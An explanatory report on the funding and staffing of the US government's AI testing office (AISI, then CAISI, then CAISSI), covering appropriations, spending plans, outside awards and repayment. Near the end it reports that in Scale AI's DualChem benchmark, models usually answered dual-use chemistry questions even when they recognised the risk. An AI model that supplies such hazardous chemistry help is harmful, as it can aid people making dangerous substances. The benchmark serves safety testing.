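# The budget and staffing of the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, CAISI

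## The office, its three names and how federal money and staff work

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US government's office for testing advanced AI models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Trump administration recast it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its present name came into use in autumn 2026. It has been the same office under all three names. It is very small, with about $10 million a year, while NIST receives more than $1 billion.

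### What the center does

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's own web page, the center is the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of what their models can do, focusing mainly on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones, checks the foreign ones for backdoors, and helps write guidelines and voluntary standards.

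The center needs these agreements because it has no other way to get access to a company's unreleased model. NIST (2026) described them in a March 2026 briefing for its advisory committee. Under a memorandum of understanding, the center gets privileged access to a model before and after release, and the developer waives its terms of service so that testers can try to break the model's safeguards. Research agreements with outside groups, such as the evaluator METR and the think tank RAND, give the center access to private benchmarks and data. The center can test a model without the developer's consent only if the model's weights are downloadable, and it has tested several Chinese models of this kind.

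The center has no power to regulate, so it cannot license a model, block a release or fine a developer, and Trump has not moved to change that. His executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The same section states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It gives a consulting role to the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, and does not mention the center.

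The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the 2025 change, said the center "will continue to operate within NIST". Press accounts sometimes get this wrong. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the center as an independent division of the Commerce Department. The difference matters because an independent division might have its own budget, whereas the center is funded from a share of NIST's.

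### Three names

| Date | Event | Name |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Biden administration announces the office, days after Biden signs an executive order on AI | AISI |
| 7 February 2024 | Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo names Elizabeth Kelly as first director | AISI |
| 3 June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recasts the office, with a new statement of its tasks | CAISI |
| Probably between 29 September and 12 October 2026 | The present name comes into use | CAISSI |

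The institute was founded in 2023 if founding means the announcement, or in roughly early 2024 if it means the start of a staffed office. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unsigned wiki, dates the announcement to the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three months later, NIST wrote in a single paragraph of *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* both that the institute "will be established" at NIST and that it "was established" there.

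The 2025 date is more certain. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates Lutnick's announcement to 3 June, and NIST says he "re-established" the office in June 2025.

Nobody seems to have announced the third name, so its date has to be inferred. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), which probably prompted the change. The order set no deadline for agencies to switch (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026), but NIST's topic page on the technology, *Super intelligence* (2017), uses the new term and was last modified on 30 September, a day after the order. The center's new name appears by 12 October in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). On 16 October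 it appears on a government document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which the center wrote with two security agencies.

The order did not require agencies to rewrite what they had already issued. The center's page therefore still lists a 2026 model assessment under the name CAISI, and anyone searching for the center's budget or staff has to try all three names.

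### From the president's request to NIST's spending plan

Under the Constitution, a federal agency may spend only what Congress has appropriated. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend money in a given period, usually one fiscal year (FY). The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and takes its number from the year in which it ends, so FY2025 began in October 2024. Szakal (2025), in *NIST Budget Update*, charted the route that NIST's money takes; Christopher Szakal was then acting director of the agency's Program Coordination Office. In outline it goes like this:

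1. The president sends Congress a budget request. It is a proposal and may come to nothing. For FY2026 Trump asked for $832.0 million for the whole of NIST, against the $1,157.0 million that Congress had provided for FY2025.
2. Subcommittees in the House and the Senate each write a spending bill, usually with a report on how they want agencies to use the money. Their figures often differ, and neither bill gives NIST anything to spend.
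3. The two chambers agree on one text and the president signs it. Only now is there an appropriation.
4. With the law comes an explanatory statement, in which the appropriations committees tell agencies how to divide the money. The law tends to set one sum for a large account. An office as small as the center is more likely to turn up in the statement.
5. NIST drafts a spending plan. The Commerce Department and the White House's Office of Management and Budget review it, and then it goes to Congress for approval.

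Approval of a spending plan can take most of the year it covers. When Szakal spoke on 11 June 2025, more than eight months into FY2025, he still had only an estimated date for Congress's approval of that year's plan. By then the FY2026 request was before Congress, and NIST was about to start planning for FY2027. A budget figure from that month could therefore be for any of three fiscal years, and it could be a requested, enacted or planned amount.

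When Congress has not finished its bills by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous level. Most last for weeks or months, but the one for FY2025 covered the full year, and Szakal described the result for NIST's laboratories and buildings as flat funding. A continuing resolution generally leaves out new instructions for individual programs, and agencies normally may not use the money to start new ones. It therefore suits an old program with steady costs better than a young office that needs to grow, which gets last year's money at most.

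An authorization is a different kind of law from an appropriation, though news reports often confuse the two. Congress uses an authorization to set up a program, define its duties and perhaps suggest a funding level for future years. It provides no money, so if Congress authorized $50 million a year for the center but appropriated nothing more, the center's budget would not grow. An authorization could, however, give the center a basis in statute. Every step in the table of names came from the executive branch, which is why a cabinet secretary could rewrite the center's tasks by announcement.

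### Why "up to" is a ceiling

Explanatory statements often provide "up to" a certain amount for some purpose, which sets a maximum but no minimum. Suppose the committees allow up to $10 million for the center out of NIST's laboratory account. NIST complies whether it spends $10 million or $1 million on the center. Any remainder stays in the laboratory account, where NIST can use it for other research. To guarantee the center at least $10 million, the committees would have to write "not less than" $10 million.

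The ceiling also appears in a document that does not, on its own, have the force of law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that when Congress appropriates a lump sum without restricting its use in the statute, what committees write about that sum elsewhere creates no legal duty for the agency. Agencies mostly do as the committees ask anyway, because the same committees write next year's bill and see the spending plan. But this political pressure works better for a large program with supporters in Congress than for a small office that the plan may not list separately.

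When Congress provides "up to" a certain amount for the center, NIST can spend less, so a headline that Congress "gave" the center that sum can be wrong even if the figure is right. Checking the claim requires knowing what NIST actually spent. The "up to" amount also doesn't cap the center's total resources, since other agencies and other funds can add to it.

### The accounts

NIST's money comes in three main accounts. The amounts here are those Szakal gave for FY2025.

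| Account | What it pays for | FY2025, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) | NIST's laboratories, and the center | 857.2 |
| Industrial Technology Services | Support for manufacturers | 212.0 |
| Construction of Research Facilities (CRF) | Buildings, maintenance and major repairs | 87.8 |
| Total | | 1,157.0 |

NIST needs authority from Congress to transfer money between its accounts. Without it, NIST cannot use savings on a repair, which are held in its construction account (CRF), to pay the center's engineers. It has much more freedom to move money within its research account (STRS), where the center competes for funding with programs ranging from neutron research to fire safety.

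NIST's totals can also be misleading because they can include earmarks, the sums that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects. The agency's funding fell by about a fifth, from $1,460.0 million in FY2024 to $1,157.0 million in FY2025, entirely because earmarks fell from $303.0 million to zero. Excluding earmarks, all three accounts were level, and NIST's own laboratories had $857.2 million in both years.

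### Positions, FTEs and probation

Federal budget documents count staff in positions and full-time equivalents (FTEs), neither of which is a count of people. A position is an approved job, whether or not anyone holds it. An FTE is one person's full year of paid work, so two people who each work half the year count as one FTE.

An office with 20 positions might have 12 people who work there all year, four who start on 1 April, halfway through the fiscal year, and four vacancies. Its size could correctly be given as 20 positions, 14 FTEs or, on the last day of the year, 16 people. These numbers differ most in a new or growing office, because hiring takes months and each person who starts late in the year adds only a fraction of an FTE. Contractors may do much of the work, but they don't count toward the agency's FTEs, and a journalist who asks how many people work at the center may or may not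 be told about them.

A probationary employee is a federal worker who is new to a job. Probation usually lasts one or two years, and during that time the agency can dismiss the worker quickly and with little process. A permanent employee generally has a right to advance notice, a chance to reply and an appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' cases. Probation depends on the appointment much more than on experience, so a senior researcher who arrives from an AI company also starts on probation.

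This exposes a young office far more than an old one. The center got its first director in February 2024. Anyone who joined it from outside the government after that month was still in their first year of service in February 2025. Another NIST laboratory might have had only a few such people.

### Why the record is hard to read

The center has no budget line of its own in the figures NIST presents. Szakal planned to spend $10.0 million of STRS funds on AI in FY2025, for research, test methods, guidance and standards, but did not say how much would go to the center. In its 2026 briefing, NIST listed the center as one of its three AI efforts. The other two were the Information Technology Laboratory, which has a long-standing program of AI measurement and standards, and a group that manages the agency's own use of AI.

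ABC News reported that the center alone is allocated $10 million a year. If that was also true in FY2025 and Szakal's figure covered all of NIST's AI work, the center would have received the entire sum and the laboratory nothing, which seems unlikely. The two figures probably measure different things and match by coincidence, but neither source gives enough detail to be sure.

Staff numbers are even scarcer. NIST does not appear to publish a regular headcount for the center. Szakal reported that NIST had shrunk by about 420 employees by May 2025, through voluntary departures and cuts in probationary staff, but that number covers the whole agency. The 2026 briefing described the center's partners, tests and publications in some detail but gave no budget or staff total. The remaining sources are press reports and occasional remarks by officials, which seldom make clear whether a number refers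 to positions, FTEs or people at work, or whether it includes contractors.

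## The annual appropriation from 2024 to 2026

Congress first provided up to $10 million for the center in March 2024, and the ceiling was the same in FY2026. In between, the Biden administration asked for a large increase for AI and the Trump administration asked for deep cuts across NIST, but Congress accepted neither. NIST has not published what the center spent in any of the three years, although its later budget documents narrow the possible range a little.

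| Fiscal year | President's request | Committee positions | Enacted for the center | What reached the center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing; the center did not exist yet | Senate report also predates the center | Up to $10 million | Unknown |
| 2025 | An unstated part of a $47.7 million increase for AI | House: support for AI research, no amount | No new amount; laboratory funding stayed flat | Probably about $10 million planned; spending unknown |
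| 2026 | No increases, and cuts across NIST | Senate: $6 million | Up to $10 million, inside at least $55 million for AI | Probably $10 million to $11 million planned; spending unknown |

These amounts leave out money from other sources, such as an award from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government-wide fund for technology projects.

### FY2024: the first $10 million

Biden sent Congress the FY2024 request in March 2023, eight months before the administration announced the AI Safety Institute, so the request included no money for it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 118-62*, from July 2023, also predates the announcement. It recommended $12 million more than in FY2023 for NIST's part in setting standards for critical and emerging technologies.

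In a letter of 5 January 2024, four senators then asked for the center by name and requested $10 million to establish it (U.S. Senate, 2024). Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell wrote to Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran, who led the subcommittee responsible for the bill that funds NIST. The four senators understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in measuring what models can do and in red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and that it would also form a joint research center and support a consortium of outside organizations.

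The law Biden signed on 9 March 2024 provided the $10 million sought for the institute, but only as a maximum. In the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, Chuck Schumer announced "up to $10 million" and called it a down payment. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the four senators praised "$10 million in initial funding", omitting "up to". The news site Ripon Advance also omitted it.

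Section 4 of the law gives the explanatory statement, which contains the ceiling, the same effect as a statement from a conference committee, the group of members that traditionally settles differences between the House and the Senate (Congressional Record, 2024). A conference committee's statement isn't law either, so section 4 did not make the ceiling law or oblige NIST to spend anything on the center.

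The same law cut NIST's overall budget. *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill*, an article in the trade publication MeriTalk, described the cuts to NIST and its parent department as relatively modest. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* and *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* together show where the money went. The table lists earmarks separately, and some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

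| $ million | FY2023 | FY2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories (STRS), without earmarks | 890.5 | 857.2 | −33.3 |
| Support for manufacturers | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| Buildings (CRF), without earmarks | 130.0 | 87.8 | −42.2 |
| Earmarks | 394.8 | 303.1 | −91.7 |
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | −167.3 |

The cut to NIST's regular budget was 10.3%. NIST also received $40 million in disaster funds in FY2023, and counting that money raises the cut to 12.4%. A figure of nearly 12% is roughly right only if it includes the disaster funds. More than half of the reduction was in earmarks, which the center could not have used.

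Congress cut NIST's laboratory account by $33.3 million, or 3.7%, while asking the agency to start a new program with money from that account. The center's $10 million had to come out of what remained, leaving less for other laboratory programs. That gave NIST a reason to spend less than the $10 million ceiling, though there is no evidence on whether it did.

The timing may also have held spending down. By 9 March more than five months of the fiscal year had passed, and the center had only just got its first director. NIST would have struggled to spend $10 million on new staff by the end of September. It could still have signed contracts, and the rules for its laboratory account allow it to keep some of the money for the following year.

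### FY2025: a large request and a flat year

In March 2024, the month the FY2024 law passed, NIST requested $47.7 million for AI in FY2025 on top of a base of $35.0 million, with 44 new positions. Its total request for FY2025 was $1,498.5 million.

NIST's $47.7 million request covered both the AI Safety Institute and a broader program of AI research, standards and testing, but NIST did not divide the amount between them. The institute's share could have been most of the money or a small fraction of it, so citing the full $47.7 million would overstate the amount requested for the institute.

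About $14.0 million of the increase was for grants and $13.5 million for research and development contracts, while pay and benefits for new staff came to only $5.7 million. NIST was evidently planning to pay outside researchers for much of the work. The 44 positions included 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists. NIST's performance measure was the number of benchmarks it would evaluate with new AI testbeds. It projected three in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029, and none without the increase.

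The request had wide support outside Congress. In April the Federation of American Scientists (2024), a policy research group, joined four other organizations in a letter asking Congress to provide the full amount, which they rounded to $48 million, and objecting to the cuts in the law that had just passed. More than 80 groups signed, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union. The letter covered all of NIST's AI work, including the center, so it does not give the missing figure.

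In July, the House Appropriations Committee (2024) recommended $1,415.0 million for NIST. This was $83.5 million below the request, although the committee recommended $28 million more than the administration had requested for the laboratory account. It supported AI research "within NIST's core mission objectives" but specified no amount and did not name the center in that passage. It also offered "up to the request" for critical and emerging technologies, which would have let NIST spend the full increase on AI without requiring it to spend any.

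The full-year continuing resolution that Congress passed in March 2025 kept the laboratories' funding at its FY2024 level and did not fund the proposed AI increase or any other new proposal.

The resolution also gave the center no new figure of its own, so its share depended on the spending plans that the Commerce Department and NIST drew up. Congress had required a plan within 45 days. In July 2025, with less than three months of the fiscal year left, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) that Commerce and two science agencies had failed to provide a substantive one. In response, it reduced the department's freedom to transfer money.

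The $10.0 million that Szakal planned to spend on AI was probably for the center. It must have been one part of NIST's AI line, which was $51.0 million in FY2025 according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, from spring 2026. Congress had given the center $10.0 million for FY2024, and NIST probably carried that figure forward, but no public document confirms this.

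The FY2025 AI line of $51.0 million and 81 positions is not directly comparable with the March 2024 AI base of $35.0 million and 28 positions. NIST's AI work can't have grown that much in a year of flat funding and staff losses. NIST has reorganized its budget categories since March 2024, and the new AI line probably includes work that it used to count elsewhere.

### FY2026: a floor for AI and a ceiling for the center

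The Trump administration's first full budget request for NIST proposed $831.9 million and listed no increases. It would cut laboratory programs by $125.5 million (17%) and 556 positions compared with FY2024.

NIST said the cuts would let it invest in priorities such as AI and quantum science. It named atomic spectroscopy, firearm forensics and health IT testing among the programs it would reduce. But in describing its AI plans, NIST gave no amount and did not mention the center. Under this request, the center would have competed for money in a laboratory account of $707.2 million, $150 million less than the year before.

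The Senate committee rejected most of the cuts. In July 2025 it recommended $1,006.6 million for the laboratory account, including earmarks, and $6 million for the center. NIST would receive the FY2024 amount for its basic AI research "in addition". If that amount included the center's earlier $10 million, the $6 million was extra; otherwise, the center's ceiling would fall by 40%. The committee described the $6 million as a way "to further expand" NIST's AI work, which suggests that it was extra, but the text is ambiguous.

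The committee wanted more work from NIST. It told the agency to prioritize testing for capabilities that could cause large-scale catastrophic harm, and encouraged it to build the capacity to test the most capable models before release. It also asked for regular unclassified assessments of foreign models, including Chinese ones. These instructions were for NIST as a whole, but they describe much of the center's work.

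The final bill appeared on 5 January 2026. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 on 8 January, and the Senate by 82 to 15 a week later. *FY26 Appropriations*, an analysis by the budget research service Federal Budget IQ, quotes the bill's explanatory statement, under which NIST was to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" was for expanding that work through CAISI.

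The center's $10 million is part of the $55 million Congress gave NIST for AI, so the total is not $65 million. The Senate committee's earlier text presented two separate sums, which may have encouraged readers to add them. NIST reported $56.0 million for its AI line in FY2026 and put the center's existing base at $11 million. If the center's money came on top of the $55 million, the line would have to be about $66 million. When the center receives its full $10 million, the rest of NIST's AI work is guaranteed at least $45 million.

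With this wording, Congress guaranteed the size of NIST's AI program but let NIST decide how much of the money the center gets. NIST would break the committees' instructions if it spent $50 million on AI, but not if it spent $55 million and gave the center nothing.

Some general rules limit that freedom. Federal Budget IQ reports that agencies must follow the explanatory statement, submit a spending plan within 45 days and get the committees' approval before reducing any program that the statement lists. The Senate Appropriations Committee had described a similar rule, under which an agency must notify the committees 30 days before moving more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less, to a different purpose. For a $10 million program, both limits are $500,000. So if NIST's plan gave the center $10 million, NIST couldn't move a large part of that elsewhere without the committees knowing. The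 rules protect the center much less if the plan gives it a smaller amount from the start.

NIST's whole laboratory account rose by $392 million to $1,249.2 million, but $405.3 million of that total was earmarks. Without them, the laboratories had $843.9 million, about $13 million less than in FY2025. Within that amount, AI gained $5.0 million, biotechnology $16.3 million and quantum science $28.0 million, while NIST's core measurement programs lost $56.8 million. None of the AI increase had to go to the center.

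### The AI money NIST did not commit

NIST reports the obligations of the AI budget line that contains the center. An agency obligates money when it legally commits to pay, for example by signing a contract, and the cash may leave the Treasury much later.

| NIST's AI line | FY2025, actual | FY2026, planned |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriated, $ million | 51.0 | 56.0 |
| Obligated, $ million | 38.2 | 70.0 |
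| Positions | 81 | 93 |
| FTEs | 67 | 82 |

In FY2025 NIST obligated $12.8 million (25%) less for AI than Congress had provided. No other laboratory budget line had nearly as large a shortfall. NIST obligated at least 97% of the appropriations for quantum science and for biotechnology, and it used money from earlier years to obligate slightly more than the appropriation for the neutron research center.

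Vacancies explain only part of the difference. The AI line had 67 FTEs for 81 positions, or 83%, the same proportion as the laboratory account as a whole. The 14 missing FTEs would have saved roughly $3 million in pay and benefits at the salaries NIST lists for senior scientists. The other $10 million or so was probably for contracts, grants and equipment that NIST had not committed to by the end of September. NIST has not given a reason. One possibility is that Congress settled the budget halfway through the year and the spending plan was still unfinished months later. Another is that priorities changed while the administration was recasting the center.

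The gap is almost no help in estimating how much the center itself obligated. If $10.0 million of the $51.0 million was for the center and $41.0 million for other AI work, the center could have obligated its full share while the rest of NIST fell behind. It could also have obligated only part of its share, or nothing, since the shortfall is larger than $10.0 million.

NIST began FY2025 with $51.2 million of unobligated laboratory money from earlier years, and some of the $38.2 million it obligated for AI may have come from that money. If so, more than $12.8 million of the new appropriation was left over.

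NIST can use the leftover money in the next year, so it could plan to obligate $70.0 million for AI in FY2026 with an appropriation of $56.0 million. About $14 million would come from earlier years. Actual AI spending for FY2026 may well be below $70.0 million, because NIST assumes in its submissions that it will use up its entire balance in the current year. In March 2024 it showed nothing left over at the end of FY2024, but it then carried $51.2 million into FY2025. By the end of FY2025 the balance had grown to $81.0 million.

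NIST ended FY2025 with unspent AI money, which suggests that a lack of appropriations was not the only thing holding back its AI work that year. The underspending does not show that the center had more than it needed. An agency can have unspent funds while one of its programs is short of people, if contracts are late, hiring is slow or the funds belong to a different office.

### $10 million or $11 million

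In its FY2027 submission, NIST describes the proposed increase for the center as an addition to an "existing base of $11 million", but the explanatory statement for FY2026 allowed up to $10 million. NIST does not explain the difference.

More likely, the figures differ because they are for different years. In a federal budget document, the base for FY2027 is what Congress provided for FY2026 plus the expected rise in the cost of doing the same work. NIST estimated that rise at $0.947 million for the whole AI line. If it assigned the entire rise to the center, the center's base would be $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million. Adding the requested increase of $16.053 million gives exactly $27 million, the total that NIST requested for the center.

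This would be an odd way to divide the cost increase, because the center has less than a fifth of the AI money. Its proportional share would be about $0.17 million, and the base would then round to $10 million. NIST may have started from a target of $27 million and worked backwards.

Alternatively, NIST may have given the center more than $10 million in FY2026. The AI line was $56.0 million, $1 million above the minimum Congress had set, and that extra million could have gone to the center. NIST would then have slightly exceeded the ceiling in the explanatory statement, which agencies normally avoid. In either case, the $11 million is a planning figure and does not show that Congress increased the center's budget. The safest description for FY2026 is a ceiling of $10 million, with roughly that amount planned.

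### What flat funding means in practice

The same $10 million buys less each year as costs rise. NIST estimated that its laboratory account would need 2.7% more in FY2025, and 1.7% more in FY2027, to continue the same work. If costs rose at a rate between those two, $10 million in FY2026 bought what $9.5 million to $9.7 million would have bought in FY2024. At 3% a year, the equivalent is $9.4 million.

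That is a loss of about $300,000 to $600,000 a year by FY2026. A senior scientist at the salary NIST lists, $143,913, costs nearly $200,000 with benefits, so the center could afford roughly two or three fewer of them than if its budget had kept up with costs. That would be noticeable in a small office, but inflation has been a fairly minor problem compared with the budget's failure to grow beyond its first-year level. The senators who proposed $10 million in January 2024 described it as initial funding for an office that was still being set up. The appropriations for all three years total about $30 million at most, less than the increase for AI that NIST requested for FY2025 alone.

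The center's $10 million was about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's annual budget, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News. That implies a British budget of around $80 million, more than the $56.0 million NIST had for all of its AI work in FY2026.

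## Money from outside the annual appropriation

In July 2024, four months after Congress first allowed up to $10 million for the center, NIST won another $10 million for it from the Technology Modernization Fund. No other outside source is known to have given the center a comparable sum. The money was a one-time award for one project, and NIST has to repay at least part of it.

### The award from application to payment

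Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017, mainly to help agencies replace old computer systems. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for much of the government, runs it. An agency proposes a project, and a board of senior federal officials decides whether to recommend it. GSA and the agency then sign an agreement on what the money is for and how much of it the agency will repay. GSA releases the money in instalments as the agency meets its milestones, according to the fund's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024).

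The Technology Modernization Fund had called for AI proposals, received 40 inquiries from agencies, and concluded that every civilian agency wanted guidance on using AI. NIST's project was meant to meet that need rather than replace an old system. The AI Safety Institute was supposed to develop tests and standards once, so that each agency would not have to develop its own. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) quotes Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, as saying the money would "build the foundation" of the institute.

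The project's stated purpose, helping federal agencies adopt AI safely, is narrower than the center's whole job, but the planned work covers much of what the center does anyway. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* includes building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and assessing "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities that can serve both harmless and harmful ends.

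The payments appear in apportionments, the documents in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) approves how much an agency may use from each account. NIST received the first $5.7 million in FY2024, according to *Scientific and Technical Research and Services* on OpenOMB, a website that republishes these documents. That money came from the American Rescue Plan, the 2021 pandemic relief law. The other $4.3 million followed in FY2025.

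### The $4.3 million from GSA

NIST's FY2027 budget submission lists $4.3 million received from GSA in FY2025 "for IT modernization", without naming a project. This is almost certainly the second instalment of the award, because OpenOMB's *Technology Modernization Fund* shows a transfer of the same amount, in the same year and to the same NIST account, for "Improving AI Evaluations for a Smarter Future". The FY2025 edition of OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services* shows that the laboratory account's line for the fund rose from $5.7 million to $10.0 million when OMB added the $4.3 million.

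The change of project name could make one award look like two. In FY2024 the project was called "Pioneering AI Safety for a Smarter Future". The fund now lists one NIST project, under the newer name, with a total of $10.0 million, all of it transferred. That total already includes GSA's $4.3 million, so adding the two figures would count the $4.3 million twice.

NIST has been slow to use the money. The table combines OMB's figures, including those in an April 2026 apportionment (OMB, 2026), with the fund's record of how much NIST has legally committed.

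| $ million | Received | Committed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | 5.7 | 0 | 5.7 |
| FY2025 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Since October 2025 | 0 | 1.4 so far | 3.8 |

The $5.2 million left at the end of FY2025 is part of the $81.0 million in unspent laboratory money that NIST carried into FY2026. The $38.2 million that NIST committed to AI in FY2025 probably includes the $4.8 million from the award. If so, about $33.4 million came from NIST's own funds, and the shortfall against the $51.0 million appropriated for AI was at least $17.6 million, rather than the $12.8 million difference between NIST's totals.

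### What NIST has to repay

When NIST won the award, agencies were expected to repay the full amount if their projects would save them money, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Funding & repayment* (2024). For urgent projects without such savings, agencies could propose to repay 50% or 75%. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) that agencies had to repay at least half unless both GSA and OMB approved an exception. Any savings from NIST's project would go mostly to other agencies, so NIST probably agreed to repay only part of the award. The fund does not publish the amount NIST agreed to repay.

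NIST has made 20% of its expected repayment to the Technology Modernization Fund. The fund's *Our investments* defines this percentage as a share of the agreed repayment, which may be much less than $10 million.

| Share to be repaid | Total, $ million | Repaid so far (20%) | What NIST keeps in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

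The first payment is due within 12 months of a transfer, and the rest should be spread fairly evenly over up to five years. A figure of 20% is consistent with five equal annual payments, which NIST would finish in 2029 or 2030. An early 2026 version of the Technology Modernization Fund's *Our investments* suggests that NIST made the first payment while more than 40% of the award was still uncommitted.

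Under the same rules, an agency must repay the money from its existing budget and may not plan on asking Congress for an increase to cover it. It is not known whether the payments come from the center's share of the laboratory account or from other NIST programs. The source matters to the center because one payment of $1 million to $2 million is 10% to 20% of its usual annual funding.

### The $15 million estimate

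The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that the center had about $15 million for FY2026. That total is the $10 million appropriation plus half of the award, which the think tank calls a loan. It counted only half because it spread the award evenly over FY2025 and FY2026.

This figure is very close to the money available. NIST entered FY2026 with $5.2 million of the award, for a total of $15.2 million if the center also received its full $10 million. The figure is probably higher than actual spending, because NIST had committed only $1.4 million of that $5.2 million at the latest count.

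The $15 million total is least useful as a measure of the center's normal budget, though IFP uses it that way when it compares the administration's later request with a "$15 million baseline". When the award ends, the total falls by a third, to $10 million, if Congress renews the appropriation. If the center also has to make the repayments, it has $8 million to $9 million a year to work with until 2029 or 2030. NIST's own baseline for the center is $11 million, which excludes the award.

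IFP puts the full cost of one technical specialist at about $350,000 a year, including overhead, so the $5 million in its estimate would pay for roughly 14 of them. The effect of losing this money depends on how NIST spent it. NIST can let a contract end, but it needs another source for the salaries of any permanent staff it hired with the award. The drop in funding may be gradual, because the award has no expiry date in the laboratory account and NIST can keep spending the remaining $3.8 million into FY2027.

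A second award looks unlikely. GAO reported in July 2026 that the fund's authority to make new investments would expire at the end of September unless Congress renewed it. Even with a renewal, the terms would be worse because GSA has prioritized full repayment for new awards since May 2025.

### Other ways to pay for the center

IFP names several other channels. The only one NIST is known to have used is moving money within its laboratory account (STRS).

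In FY2025 NIST planned to put $18 million of its $857 million into AI and quantum science, according to NIST's *Budget updates and discussion*. The $10.0 million that Szakal cited for AI was probably part of this. Because the total did not grow, the money had to come from other laboratory programs, as the center's regular funding does.

IFP estimates that roughly 70% of STRS is flexible. Without earmarks, the account had $843.9 million in FY2026, and 70% of that is about $590 million, much of which already pays for NIST's scientists. IFP puts the whole account at about $1.1 billion, which would make $770 million flexible, but that is too high. Still, another $10 million for the center would take only 1.2% of the account. NIST could double the center's budget this way if its leaders ranked the center above the programs that would lose the money, and if the appropriations committees did not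 object.

The Commerce Department also has a Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which, according to IFP, usually provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time needs. There is no sign that the center has received any of this money. NIST's list of discretionary transfers into the laboratory account for FY2025 has only two entries, the $4.3 million from GSA and $1.5 million from the Justice Department for law enforcement standards. The FY2026 list has only the Justice Department transfer. Commerce could have paid for something for the center without a transfer. Because the fund is for one-time needs, it would suit buying computing equipment better than paying salaries.

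The Economy Act lets federal agencies buy services from one another, so another agency could pay the center to evaluate a model. No such payment is publicly known, but NIST accounts for most of its paid work for others in a separate working capital fund, where a small payment could easily go unnoticed. IFP considers both these payments and borrowed staff stopgaps, and thinks that together they would not support even a modest version of the center.

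Agencies with money for AI testing may also prefer to build their own capacity. In December 2025 the Technology Modernization Fund began a $28.4 million project for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. One of its three parts is infrastructure for building and testing AI models for nuclear security. The other two concern wildfires and radiation emergencies, and the fund does not give the amount for each part.

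The last channel, a nonprofit NIST Foundation, does not exist yet. The EPIC Act, introduced in the previous Congress and again in this one, would create the foundation and let it take money from companies and philanthropies. IFP sees it as a way to pay for fellowships and joint projects with industry, while appropriations would still cover the center's core work. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The foundation could also take donations from the developers whose models the center tests, so the bill's value to the center would depend heavily on how well the foundation kept donors out of decisions about testing.

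### Tests built by companies

Companies already help the center by contributing work. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the center. Madison Alder reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the benchmark has 600 chemistry questions that experts selected and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a dangerous substance, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests.

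Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they recognized a question as dual-use. Scale had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

The partnership with Scale is a cooperative research and development agreement, announced in February 2025. By law, NIST may contribute staff and equipment under such an agreement but may not pay the partner. The center therefore gets a test it might not have been able to afford, and none of Scale's work appears in the center's budget.

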